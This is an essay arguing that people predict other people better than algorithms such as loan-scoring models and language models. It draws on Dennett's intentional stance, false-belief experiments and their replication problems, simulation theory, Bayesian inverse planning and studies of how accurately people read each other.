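# Why people predict other people more easily than algorithms

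## What is meant by a theory of mind for people and none for algorithms?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. People routinely use it on one another, mostly without noticing. They have no comparable capacity for algorithms, a term that now covers systems ranging from a points formula for loan applications to a neural network that writes text.

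The difference shows up when people try to predict the next mistake from the last one. Suppose a manager sees a new colleague send a client an old version of a contract. The manager can guess that the colleague probably doesn't understand how the shared folders work, so he may send out an old price list too, but will still add up an invoice correctly. Now suppose a loan-scoring model, which estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, turns down someone who would plainly have repaid. The manager has almost no idea what the model's next error will look like. It might involve applicants of the same age, or from the same postcode, or applicants with nothing in common that a person would recognise as a similarity.

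### Theory of mind, black boxes and anthropomorphism

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), Premack and Woodruff called the ability to attribute mental states a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because anyone who assumes they exist can use them to predict behaviour. Researchers have since used the term in two senses. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), Quesque, Apperly and colleagues asked a panel of specialists to agree on a vocabulary. They recommended "mentalizing" for the general ability and "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, which is to apply folk knowledge about minds, such as the rule that different people have different beliefs. Four fifths of the panel agreed with that definition of "theory of mind". *At the heart of human communication* (2025)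 still gives the general ability as the term's usual meaning.

The wide sense of "theory of mind" also suits a comparison with machines better, because it leaves open how people predict one another. They may reason from rules of thumb about minds, or they may use simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's situation and noting how they would respond. *Vicarious representation*, a 2020 paper, uses the term for both.

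A black box is a decision-maker whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings the observer cannot follow. People mostly apply the phrase to neural networks, but a colleague's brain also fits the definition, and the manager would learn little from looking inside it. Opacity alone therefore cannot explain why the colleague is easier to predict. The difference is that the manager has a working model of the colleague but not of the neural network.

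*On seeing human* (2007) defines anthropomorphism as the tendency to read humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions into the behaviour of nonhuman agents. The habit is old and not limited to computers. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) lists wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes as examples. The habit matters for prediction because it gives people something to say about a machine when they have no better model of it.

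### Kinds of algorithm

An algorithm, in the older sense of the word, is any step-by-step procedure, such as one for sorting a list, and a patient person can carry out a short one by hand. Quiggin (2018), reviewing Ellen Broad's book *Made by Humans*, pointed out that the meaning has shifted. When people worry about algorithms today, they usually mean predictions drawn from data, such as the chance that someone convicted of a crime will reoffend. People's intuitions go wrong in different ways for each sort of algorithm.

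The simplest algorithm is a fixed scoring formula. A lender might give 20 points for a steady job and 15 for owning a home, subtract 25 for a missed payment, and require 30 points for a loan. An applicant with a steady job, a home and one missed payment scores 20 + 15 − 25 = 10, so the lender refuses the loan. Anyone with the scoring sheet can predict this exactly. People predict wrongly when they forget the sheet and picture a loan officer. If the applicant missed the payment because she was in hospital, a loan officer would have asked about that, but the formula has no entry for it.

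A trained classifier sorts cases into classes (repay or default, tumour or no tumour) by a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. Nobody wrote the rule down, and it may combine thousands of numbers in ways that match no human concept. Someone who wants to guess where the classifier will err therefore has no usable written rule to consult. They fall back on a human sense of which cases are alike and which are hard, but the classifier's rule may not match that sense.

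Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to produce text, pose nearly the opposite problem, because people readily form intuitions about them. A model answers in fluent sentences, as a person would, so people use their theory of mind to predict what it knows and where it will make mistakes. Some of these predictions are useful. Ethan Mollick, who writes about working with AI, advised in March 2024, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, that the work is easiest if one thinks of the system as "an alien person" rather than a machine that people built. He called the analogy imperfect and said that these systems have no consciousness or emotions. Experiments would be needed to find out how much users should expect the system to differ from a human.

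### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to describe the general problem of predicting a complicated thing. He distinguished three strategies, or stances, that an opponent might use to predict the computer's next move.

To predict a computer's move from the physical stance, one starts with the actual state of the hardware and applies the laws of nature to trace the energy of the input through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopelessly impractical. The stance is useful when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that the computer will not respond because it is not plugged in.

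A person taking the design stance ignores the physics and starts from what each part is for. Someone who has the program can follow its instructions and arrive at the same move, if nothing malfunctions. People take this stance toward most artefacts. For example, a typist knows that the bell will ring near the end of the line without knowing what the bell is made of.

The intentional stance treats the computer as an agent that acts rationally on beliefs and desires. Its opponent works out the best move, given the aim of checkmate, the rules and the information the computer has about the board, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as the only way to predict their moves. His definition does not imply that the computer really has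 beliefs, and a player who prefers to speak of an "information-store" will make the same predictions. The same person can take the intentional stance as an opponent, the design stance as a programmer and the physical stance as a repairman.

Dennett also listed the ways intentional predictions fail. The computer's design may have flaws that keep it from playing the best move. Its opponent may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, or the position may have no single best move. The opponent may also be the weaker player, as every human now is, since chess programs have outplayed the best humans for about twenty years. A grandmaster facing one can predict with great confidence that she will lose, but she can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could always predict them would play as well as the program.

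The intentional stance has a further limit, which matters more for the manager and the loan model. Assuming that a system is rational means assuming that it gets things right, which doesn't help predict what it will get wrong. A manager who takes this stance toward a loan model will predict that it picks out the applicants who will repay. That may be true nineteen times in twenty, but the stance gives the manager no way to tell which case will be the exception.

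The manager needs more than the assumption that the colleague is rational to foresee the colleague's next mistake. The manager also knows what people tend to forget, what confuses them in their first week, and what they find easy. Dennett imagined explorers on a distant planet who predict its inhabitants by treating them as rational. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to the inhabitants, and none of the peculiarly human inclinations or foibles. Attributing human foibles as well, as the manager does, is projection, the assumption that another agent thinks as one does oneself, or finds hard what people find hard. Projection often works between two people, but there is no obvious reason why it should work when a person predicts a loan model.

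Dennett also observes that when a prediction about a person fails, people first revise their view of what he knew or wanted, supposing for example that he didn't hear, and only later doubt his rationality. This is sensible with people, who usually do have reasons. But someone who does the same with a loan model can explain any odd refusal by assuming that something in the applicant's file justified it, and so never learn that the refusal was an error.

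### Predicting, explaining and feeling that one understands

The word "understand" can mean several things that do not always occur together. Predicting a system means knowing what it will do on a new input. Explaining it means knowing why it did what it did, well enough to say what would have happened if things had been different. People can also feel that they understand a system without being able to predict or explain it.

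People can often predict things they can't explain. Someone who has commuted on one line for years may know which train will be late but not why. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, think this is a particular risk in the study of human behaviour, because success at predicting what people do draws attention away from what remains unexplained. They ask the reader to imagine a smart pantry that observes what its owner eats, is supposed to learn the owner's preferences, and keeps the shelves stocked. The pantry might predict perfectly that its owner will finish any biscuits within reach, but that prediction doesn't show whether the owner would rather have no biscuits within reach.

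People also often explain events they did not predict. After a colleague resigns, the whole office can say why, though nobody expected it. The explanation may be right, or it may be a story that would have fitted just as well if he had stayed. People can feel that they understand in either case. Bonezzi (2022) argued that people's illusion of understanding how decisions are made is stronger for human deciders than for algorithms. If so, a person's sense of knowing how someone's mind works is poor evidence that he does, and only testing his predictions will show whether he does.

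### Two early statements of the gap

In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, a short essay for a 2015 collection on machines that think, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan observe that programmers understand each step of the programs they write, but a machine takes billions of steps, and its behaviour is not evident from the code. People overlook this because they have designed machines to do human jobs, such as driving cars and approving loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that these machines do not think like us, though it seems reasonable to imagine that they do because they act like us.

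Their main example is a model that has learned from millions of past applications for small consumer loans and outperforms human lenders. They consider questions about it that any lender would face. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change before next year, and the best available advice is to make the application look more like one that succeeded. A data scientist wants to know what further information to collect. She could choose the variables she would find useful, but the model already does better than she does by a different method, so her preferences are a weak guide. An executive wants to know whether a model that works well in the United Kingdom will also work in Brazil, and nobody can tell him or her.

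The executive's question is easier to answer about a person. If the bank sent an experienced British loan officer to São Paulo, it could make a decent guess at what she could still do (read a balance sheet, notice an evasive answer) and what she would have to learn (Portuguese, local law, what a normal payslip looks like). The guess might be wrong, but the bank would have something to base it on. For the model, the bank could find the answer by collecting Brazilian loans and running a trial, but it would lack the rough prior knowledge that tells people which tests are worth running.

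The essay relies on examples, has no data on how well people predict anything, and is partly out of date. Kleinberg and Mullainathan wrote that an algorithm has a narrow "comfort zone" outside which it soon fails, as when a model for consumer loans is applied to a few thousand complicated businesses. That was true of classifiers in 2015, but today's language models can handle a far wider range of tasks. They also wrote that the edge of the zone is hard to describe and easy to cross, which can be true however wide the zone is. A wide zone may even be worse for users, because they have more time to stop watching for the edge before they reach it.

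Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had earlier offered an explanation for the gap in a draft chapter on AI and global risk (Yudkowsky, 2006), written for a volume that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He claims that people predict other people by using their own brain as the model, imagining themselves in the other person's position and seeing how they respond. This works because the two brains are alike, and he gives an evolutionary argument for the likeness. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population, independently of the others. Then only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has the complete set. An adaptation that is so rarely complete brings almost no advantage, so selection cannot build it that way. He concludes that complex machinery must be nearly universal within a species, and that differences between individuals are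 comparatively shallow.

Yudkowsky argues that people have no justification for using their own brains to predict AI systems, but do it anyway. He pictures all possible minds as a huge map on which humans occupy one tiny circle, and says that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. As evidence that people still imagine other minds as human, he cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said that God can be in many places at once, then retold stories about God as if he were in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about a supercomputer called Uncomp and made the same kind of mistake, though less strongly. Retelling a story is different from predicting a real machine, but the finding suggests that people can know a system is unlike a human and still imagine it as one.

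The argument from the map is weaker for language models than for AI in general. Engineers train these models on an enormous quantity of human writing rather than drawing them at random from the space of possible minds, so one would expect the models to pick up some regularities of human thought, including some human mistakes. Yudkowsky has since warned against the opposite error too. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that AI works neither like a human nor like a runaway lawnmower. If they are right, a person who stops thinking of a language model as a colleague and starts thinking of it as a calculator has replaced one misleading comparison with another.

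### Three claims to test

The thesis that people have a theory of mind for people and none for algorithms consists of three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

A fair test of whether people predict other people well compares their guesses with simple statistics as well as with chance, because someone who guesses that a friend will vote as most people of her age and town do may score highly without working out what she thinks.

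Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely, but not certain, that people predict machines worse than they predict other people. A clerk with the scoring sheet can predict the formula perfectly. Even an opaque model can be more consistent than a person. A typical loan model, for example, gives the same application the same score every time, which a loan officer may not do. A proper comparison has to give the person and the machine the same tasks and specify the kind of machine.

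*People do not notice the difference.* This claim is about calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. When a well-calibrated person gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. The claim matters most in practice because executives who predict the loan model badly will pay for a trial in Brazil before lending any money there if they know their predictions are bad, but will skip the trial if they feel sure.

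## How does one person predict another?

Testing whether people predict one another from beliefs is hard because most everyday beliefs are true. If a man wants milk, a child who knows the milk is in the fridge can predict that he will go there, without considering what he believes. After Premack and Woodruff published their chimpanzee paper in 1978, Dennett and two other philosophers suggested asking for predictions about someone who is mistaken to get around this problem.

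### The false-belief task

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test in 1983. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes the story they told children. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Maxi comes back for his chocolate, and the experimenter asks the child where he will look. A child who answers from her own knowledge names the second cupboard. To answer correctly, she has to predict from what Maxi knows, which is out of date.

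No three-year-old in the original study passed, and children began to pass between the ages of four and six. Zimmer reports a 2001 meta-analysis by Henry Wellman and colleagues, in which fewer than a fifth of children aged two and a half answered correctly, and about half of those a year older did. In *Actions do not speak louder than words* (2020), Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues call these results highly replicable and note that children start to pass many different-looking versions of the task at around the same age. David Liu and colleagues found in 2008 that children in China and North America improve along similar curves, but that children in some communities reach the same level two or more years later than children in others.

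What changes at four is less clear. Perner concluded that younger children lack the concept of a belief that can be false. But the task also requires the child to set aside what she herself knows about the chocolate, a difficulty psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six and found that the younger ones were just as likely as the older ones to pass a version without that demand. Three-year-olds may therefore understand more about beliefs than their answers about Maxi suggest.

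Children later learn to reason about beliefs about beliefs (what Maxi thinks his mother thinks), which Zimmer dates to between the ages of six and eight. Adults use such reasoning when they try to outguess each other. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 67 people play 150 rounds of a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The participants always played the employee and thought the employer was another person, but it was a computer program. Their choices best fit a model in which a player considers how her choices will change what the employer expects of her.

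### Do infants already predict from beliefs?

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds, who can't follow Maxi's story, seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box without her seeing it. The infants looked longer if she then reached into the box that held the toy than if she reached into the box where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon interpreted the longer looks as surprise.

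Two years later Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tried to measure prediction more directly. They recorded where 25-month-olds looked just before an actor reached for a ball, and most of the 20 infants whose data they analysed looked first to the side where she wrongly believed the ball was.

Researchers explain these results in different ways. Nativists believe that infants already have a full theory of mind and fail Maxi's story because it demands too much language and self-control. On the two-systems account, infants have a fast but inflexible system for tracking what others have seen, and develop a slower, more flexible one later. Sceptics think the infants may have learned only a rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. The rule predicts correctly where Maxi will look, but it would fail if his sister had told him about the move, while a child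 who thinks about his beliefs would still predict correctly.

Infants may also look longer at whatever looks new. The meta-analysis *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) found that infants respond both to new sights and to events that are new in meaning. A long look therefore doesn't by itself show that an infant was surprised by how someone acted on a belief.

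More seriously, other laboratories have often failed to get the original results. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest with the original videos, and two of the original researchers took part. After exclusions for inattention and other reasons, 49 children remained, and 22 of them looked first to the correct side, about what one would expect from guessing. In the warm-up, when the actor had seen exactly where the ball was, only 49 of 90 children had looked to the correct side. The failure removes one of the main reasons for thinking that toddlers understand belief, but it isn't evidence that they don't, because the videos don't seem to reliably get toddlers to predict anything.

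Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues had already failed to find the effect in samples of 48 and 78 children (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018). Results from tasks that require infants to act have also been hard to replicate. In one such task, an experimenter puts an unfamiliar object in each of two boxes and leaves, and someone else swaps the objects. She returns, points at a box and asks for the "sefo" inside. A child who takes account of her mistake should fetch the object from the other box. Wenzel and colleagues repeated this with 48 infants aged 17 months and with older groups, and only the adults showed any understanding of her false belief. Zimmer cites a review of 65 published and unpublished studies of this general kind, in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes.

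The largest attempt so far comes from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that includes both defenders and critics of the early findings. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, began by testing whether viewers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, a simpler task than recognizing a false belief. In a cartoon, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other, and the bear either sees the move or leaves and misses it. Eye trackers and webcams recorded which exit viewers watched while the bear was in the tunnel. The 703 adults spent about 20 percentage points more of their time looking at the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was than when it did not. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, spent about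 10 points less. Nobody had predicted the toddlers' result, and the researchers cannot tell whether the toddlers failed to distinguish knowledge from ignorance or whether the film was a poor test.

Larger samples alone have not settled such questions. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consortium's first project confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, but that several later projects found no effect or the opposite of what researchers expected. It adds that infants may look longer at something out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that experiments rarely show which. There is firm evidence that children from about age four can use a person's false belief to predict what that person will do, but the evidence for younger children is still disputed.

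### Why humans might have evolved the ability

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, proposed in the 1990s, is that primates evolved large brains to cope with life in large groups, where an animal has to keep track of allies, rivals and their dealings with one another. The main evidence is that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Extrapolating this correlation to the human neocortex gives a natural group size of about 150.

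The correlation now looks weaker. Fruit-eaters also need good brains to remember which trees ripen when, and the effects of diet and group size are hard to separate because the two are related. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size but measures of social life did not. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues recalculated human group size with newer methods and found that the uncertainty range ran from a handful of people to several hundred. Even a solid correlation would show only that living in groups requires brain tissue. An animal could manage its relationships by remembering who did what to whom, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

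According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from others, rather than more intelligence in general. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well. On social tasks, such as following a gaze or copying a solution, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. Critics objected that every experimenter was human, so only the children were reading their own species. The objection weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence for a specifically social advantage, but it also suggests that apes, like people, may predict their own kind best.

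Herrmann's children were too young to pass Maxi's test, so culture may help explain how children later learn to pass it. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued in 2014 that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, from others who already can. Some of the evidence Zimmer reviews fits this view. Toddlers who use more words like "think" and "know" at two and a half do better on theory-of-mind tests at four, and practice with such words helps children under three understand knowledge and ignorance. Talkative children may be ahead for other reasons, but that doesn't explain the effect of practice. If Heyes and Frith are right, people might also learn to predict some machines well with years of practice and a teacher.

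Apes seem to know what others have seen. In 2001, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported that a low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go for food when a dominant rival had not seen where it was. Later experiments that also used competition found no sign that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films in which a person in an ape costume hid from an actor, and reported that the apes looked to where the actor wrongly believed the costumed person to be. As Kampis and colleagues note, these ape experiments use new versions of the method that failed in their own study of toddlers, so they need to be replicated before anyone can rely on them.

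### Theory or simulation?

Psychologists and philosophers have two main accounts of how people predict what someone will do in a given situation. According to theory-theory, people know everyday generalisations, such as that someone who wants a thing will go where he thinks it is, and apply them much as an engineer applies the laws of mechanics. According to the simulation account, the predictor pretends to have the other person's wants and beliefs, decides what she would do without acting on it, and expects the other person to do the same.

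In the 1980s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people a question that shows the appeal of simulation. Two travellers share a taxi that gets stuck in traffic, and both reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other was delayed and has just left. Nearly everyone says the man who just missed his plane will be more upset. Few people have learned a rule about this, and most seem to answer by imagining the situation.

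Mistakes are better evidence, because someone who uses her own mind as a model of another person's should sometimes let her own state affect the prediction. The curse of knowledge looks like a mistake of this kind. So does a result that Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein published in 2003. They asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those about to start to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. If people were applying a theory about hikers, exercise should not have affected their answers.

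Some of the evidence for theory-theory comes from child development. In a test Zimmer describes, an experimenter shows a child a sweet box that turns out to contain a pencil. The experimenter then asks what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think is in it, and what the child thought was in it before she looked. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington found in 1988 that young children often answer "a pencil" to both questions. If children understood others by consulting their own minds, we might expect them to be right at least about themselves. They seem instead to lack an idea they need to answer both questions correctly.

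In 1992, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols added an argument based on errors adults make when predicting others. They pointed to an experiment by Ellen Langer in which people who had picked their own lottery ticket asked much more to sell it than people who had been given one. Most people who hear about the experiment don't expect this result. Stich and Nichols argued that if people made predictions by running their own minds on the seller's situation, the same quirk should affect their simulation, and they would predict the result correctly. A defender of simulation can answer that imagining a ticket is different from holding one, so the procedure is sound but the predictor has applied it to the wrong situation. That may be true, but it makes simulation hard to refute unless someone can say beforehand which situations people imagine accurately.

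Dennett raised a more basic doubt about whether simulation adds anything to theory. Someone can pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind and ask herself what she would do, but her answer will depend entirely on what she knows about bridges. Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who defended simulation, agreed about the bridge but thought people are different. When one person simulates another, the same kind of process runs in both heads, so the predictor can get the right answer without knowing how the process works.

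Most researchers, including Goldman, Nichols and Stich, now accept that people predict each other through some mixture of general knowledge and imagining themselves in the other person's place. For example, a manager who wants to know how a colleague will take a bad review might use general knowledge to decide what to imagine (she is new, and her last boss shouted). He might then imagine receiving the review in her place, and correct the result because he knows he is more thick-skinned than most people.

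### Inverse planning

Both accounts leave open how people work backwards from what someone does to what she wants. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical answer in 2009. They suggested that an observer has a model of how people plan, which leads from goals to actions, and runs it in reverse. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call the part that leads from goals to actions a forward model and the reasoning back to goals an inverse model. The reversal uses Bayes' rule:

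P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, how likely the observer thought each goal was before she saw anything. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a colleague gets up from her desk in January and leaves without her coat. She is either fetching coffee from the kitchen down the corridor or going home, and on an ordinary afternoon an observer thinks these equally likely, so each has a prior of 0.5. People fetching coffee nearly always leave their coats behind, so the likelihood of her leaving without it is 0.95 if she is fetching coffee. People going home in January hardly ever do, so the likelihood is 0.05 if she is going home. Multiplying gives 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475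 for coffee and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for home, which add up to 0.5. The chance that she is fetching coffee is therefore 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95.

The observer can now predict what will happen next. If four out of five trips for coffee take less than ten minutes, the chance that the colleague is back within ten minutes is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, since someone who has gone home won't be. New evidence can change the estimate. If the observer then notices that the colleague took her bag, which people do on perhaps 30% of trips for coffee and 95% of trips home, the odds in favour of coffee fall from 19 to 1 to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86. (This treats the coat and the bag as independent once the goal is fixed.)

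The two likelihoods come from assuming that people are roughly rational. Models of this kind usually make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where value is how well the action serves the person's goal, minus its drawbacks, and β is how reliably the person picks the better action. With two options, taking the coat or leaving it, the better one has a probability of 0.95 when β times the difference in value is about 2.9. A person with a very large β always does the best thing, while the actions of a person with a β of zero have nothing to do with her goals.

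Baker and his colleagues tested the idea by showing people a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several possible goals and asking them, as it moved, where it was heading. Their answers closely matched the model's. According to Ho and Griffiths, later experiments found that adults, children and infants also take into account how much effort an action takes and what the other person can see. Some of the evidence for infants again comes from looking times. CEU's *Research Summary* describes an experiment by Bálint Varga and Ágnes Kovács in which a character could climb either of two equally near platforms, one with a view into two boxes and the other with a view into only one. The infants seemed surprised when the character chose the platform with a view into only one box.

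Suppose the observer has no idea how the agent's goals produce its actions. She can't tell whether leaving the coat is more typical of an agent fetching coffee or one going home, so she has to give both likelihoods the same value. That value cancels out, and the probability that the agent is fetching coffee stays at 0.5. She could watch all afternoon, apply Bayes' rule perfectly and learn nothing about what the agent wants. She couldn't make the further prediction about ten minutes either, because that also depends on knowing what agents like this one do. A manager looking at the refusals of an unfamiliar loan model is in nearly the same position, unless he imagines a loan officer in its place.

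The inference rule is the same in both cases. When people predict other people, they draw the likelihood from their own minds. An observer doesn't need records of past departures to know that someone going home in January wants a coat, because she has been cold herself. She can also account for human foibles that an assumption of rationality leaves out. If she has forgotten her own coat after a bad day, she already has some sense of how often that happens, and to whom.

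Research on gambling choices gives some idea of how much more data people would need to predict each other without simulation. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between pairs of gambles, with only 90 pairs to learn from. A model built from known human habits of choice won, and standard machine-learning methods mostly did worse. When researchers later collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network without any such assumptions beat every existing psychological theory. Someone who has known a colleague for a month has seen only a few dozen of the colleague's decisions, and so depends on good assumptions, which simulation provides without the need to learn them from data.

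### When one's own mind is a good guide

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect that two people share most of their mental machinery. The coat example also requires that the observer and her colleague both have bodies that suffer in the cold, feel the need to avoid it, can see that it is winter, and grew up with the same ideas about what to wear. If they differ in any of these ways, the likelihood the observer estimates from her own mind is wrong for her colleague.

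Suppose the colleague parks in a heated garage under the building, so she leaves her coat behind on 60% of her trips home. The correct chance of coffee is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.61. An observer who doesn't know about the garage will still say 0.95. The observer expects to be wrong one time in twenty but will be wrong almost two times in five, and nothing she sees will warn her. In one respect, she is worse off than an observer with equal likelihoods, who at least knows that she is guessing.

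Differences in what people can see have a similar effect. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed this in apes in 2019. Some apes had tried a screen and found that they couldn't see through it, while others had tried one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through close up. All of them then watched an actor stand behind a screen that looked the same while an object moved. Only the apes that had found their own screen opaque looked where someone who had missed the move would search. They apparently used their own experience of the screen to work out what the actor could see, which gives the right answer only if the actor's screen is the same as theirs. The study used the same kind of looking measure as the disputed work with toddlers, so its result is open to the same doubt.

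People also find it harder to read those who think and express themselves differently from them. In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles so that they seemed, for example, to coax or mock each other, then showed the animations to viewers. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising the intended interaction when an autistic person had moved the triangles. So non-autistic people had trouble too, although psychologists have often attributed such misunderstandings to a deficit in the autistic person's theory of mind. The simplest explanation is that the viewers relied on how they would have moved the triangles themselves, which was a poor guide to how an autistic person would.

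A different upbringing makes people harder to predict, but less so than one might fear. In 2002, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined studies of how well people recognise emotions across cultures. Everywhere, people did better than chance at recognising emotions in members of other cultures. They did better still with members of their own national or ethnic group, though this advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Recognising a feeling is easier than predicting what someone will do about it, so these results may understate how much culture matters for prediction. But they suggest that people can correct for differences with practice. Someone who moves abroad may misread silences at dinner in her first month, but she can usually learn what they mean, because her hosts get hungry and embarrassed for many of the same reasons she does.

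## How accurate are people's predictions of one another?

Most predictions people make about each other are so easy that nobody counts them. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that anyone who wants to know where his body will be next Thursday should ask him, because the science of mechanics won't help. If he says he will be on the three o'clock flight, his host can go to the airport and find him there. Psychologists who measure accuracy leave out such cases, because everyone would get them right, and test harder predictions instead. Their results therefore probably understate how well people predict each other in everyday life.

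### Thoughts, lies and preferences

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure how well people read each other's thoughts during a conversation. Two people sit in a waiting room while a hidden camera films them. Afterwards each watches the recording alone, stopping it to write down any thought or feeling they remember having at that point. Each then watches again, pausing where their partner stopped, and guesses what the partner wrote. Raters compare every guess with the original and give 0 points if the content is different, 1 if similar and 2 if essentially the same. Each person's score is their total as a percentage of the maximum.

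When people guess what someone is thinking during a short conversation, strangers score about 20% on average, and close friends and married couples about 30 to 35%. Hardly anyone reaches 60%. These scores are better than they sound, because a passing thought could be about almost anything and blind guesses would score very low. Still, even people who have been married for years miss most of their spouse's thoughts, and they may not realise it. In 1997 William Swann and Michael Gill reported that couples who had been together longer were more confident about predicting each other's answers, but no more accurate.

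People are worse still at catching lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying, without equipment or background information. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards believing what they heard.

Outside the laboratory, this tendency to believe people is sensible. Suppose 95 of every 100 statements a person hears are true. Someone who believes all of them will be right 95 times. Someone who judges each statement as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants did will be right about 60 times (0.61 × 95 + 0.47 × 5). Real listeners don't scrutinise every remark, and they would be less suspicious if they knew that most speakers were honest. But the example suggests that people often predict each other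 correctly with little insight, because others are usually honest.

When people know little about someone else, they often use themselves as a guide. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that about 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed about 33%. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) count the tendency to judge others by oneself among the most reliable egocentric biases.

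Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that students who agreed and students who refused were not necessarily mistaken to guess differently about how many others would agree. If a student starts out thinking every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and her only evidence is her own answer, Bayes' rule gives an expected share of (yeses + 1) / (answers + 2). That is 67% if she agreed and 33% if she refused, and the students' guesses were very close to these figures. Projecting one's own answer onto others becomes a bias when people have better evidence and still favour their own answer. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people do this, even when they also know how several others answered.

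People sometimes predict others less accurately because they assume too little similarity. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Stephen Hoch in which married couples tried to allow for their differences when predicting each other's preferences. On balance, they would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their partner shared their own preferences.

### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for understanding someone better is to put yourself in their shoes. Eyal and colleagues described tests of this advice to 336 people, and about two thirds expected participants who followed it to do better. The researchers then ran 25 experiments. Across these, participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told fake smiles from genuine ones, tried to spot lies, and predicted what their partners liked to do and buy. The researchers told some participants to imagine being the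 other person, while others just did the task.

Telling participants to take another person's perspective made them try harder and sometimes made them more confident, but it did not make them consistently more accurate, and if anything they did slightly worse. They relied less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no better. A man who stops assuming that his wife shares his taste in films still has to guess what she likes, and he may guess wrong. In a series of negotiations that Eyal and colleagues cite, people who adopted their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, warns that taking the other side's perspective can push people in a conflict further apart.

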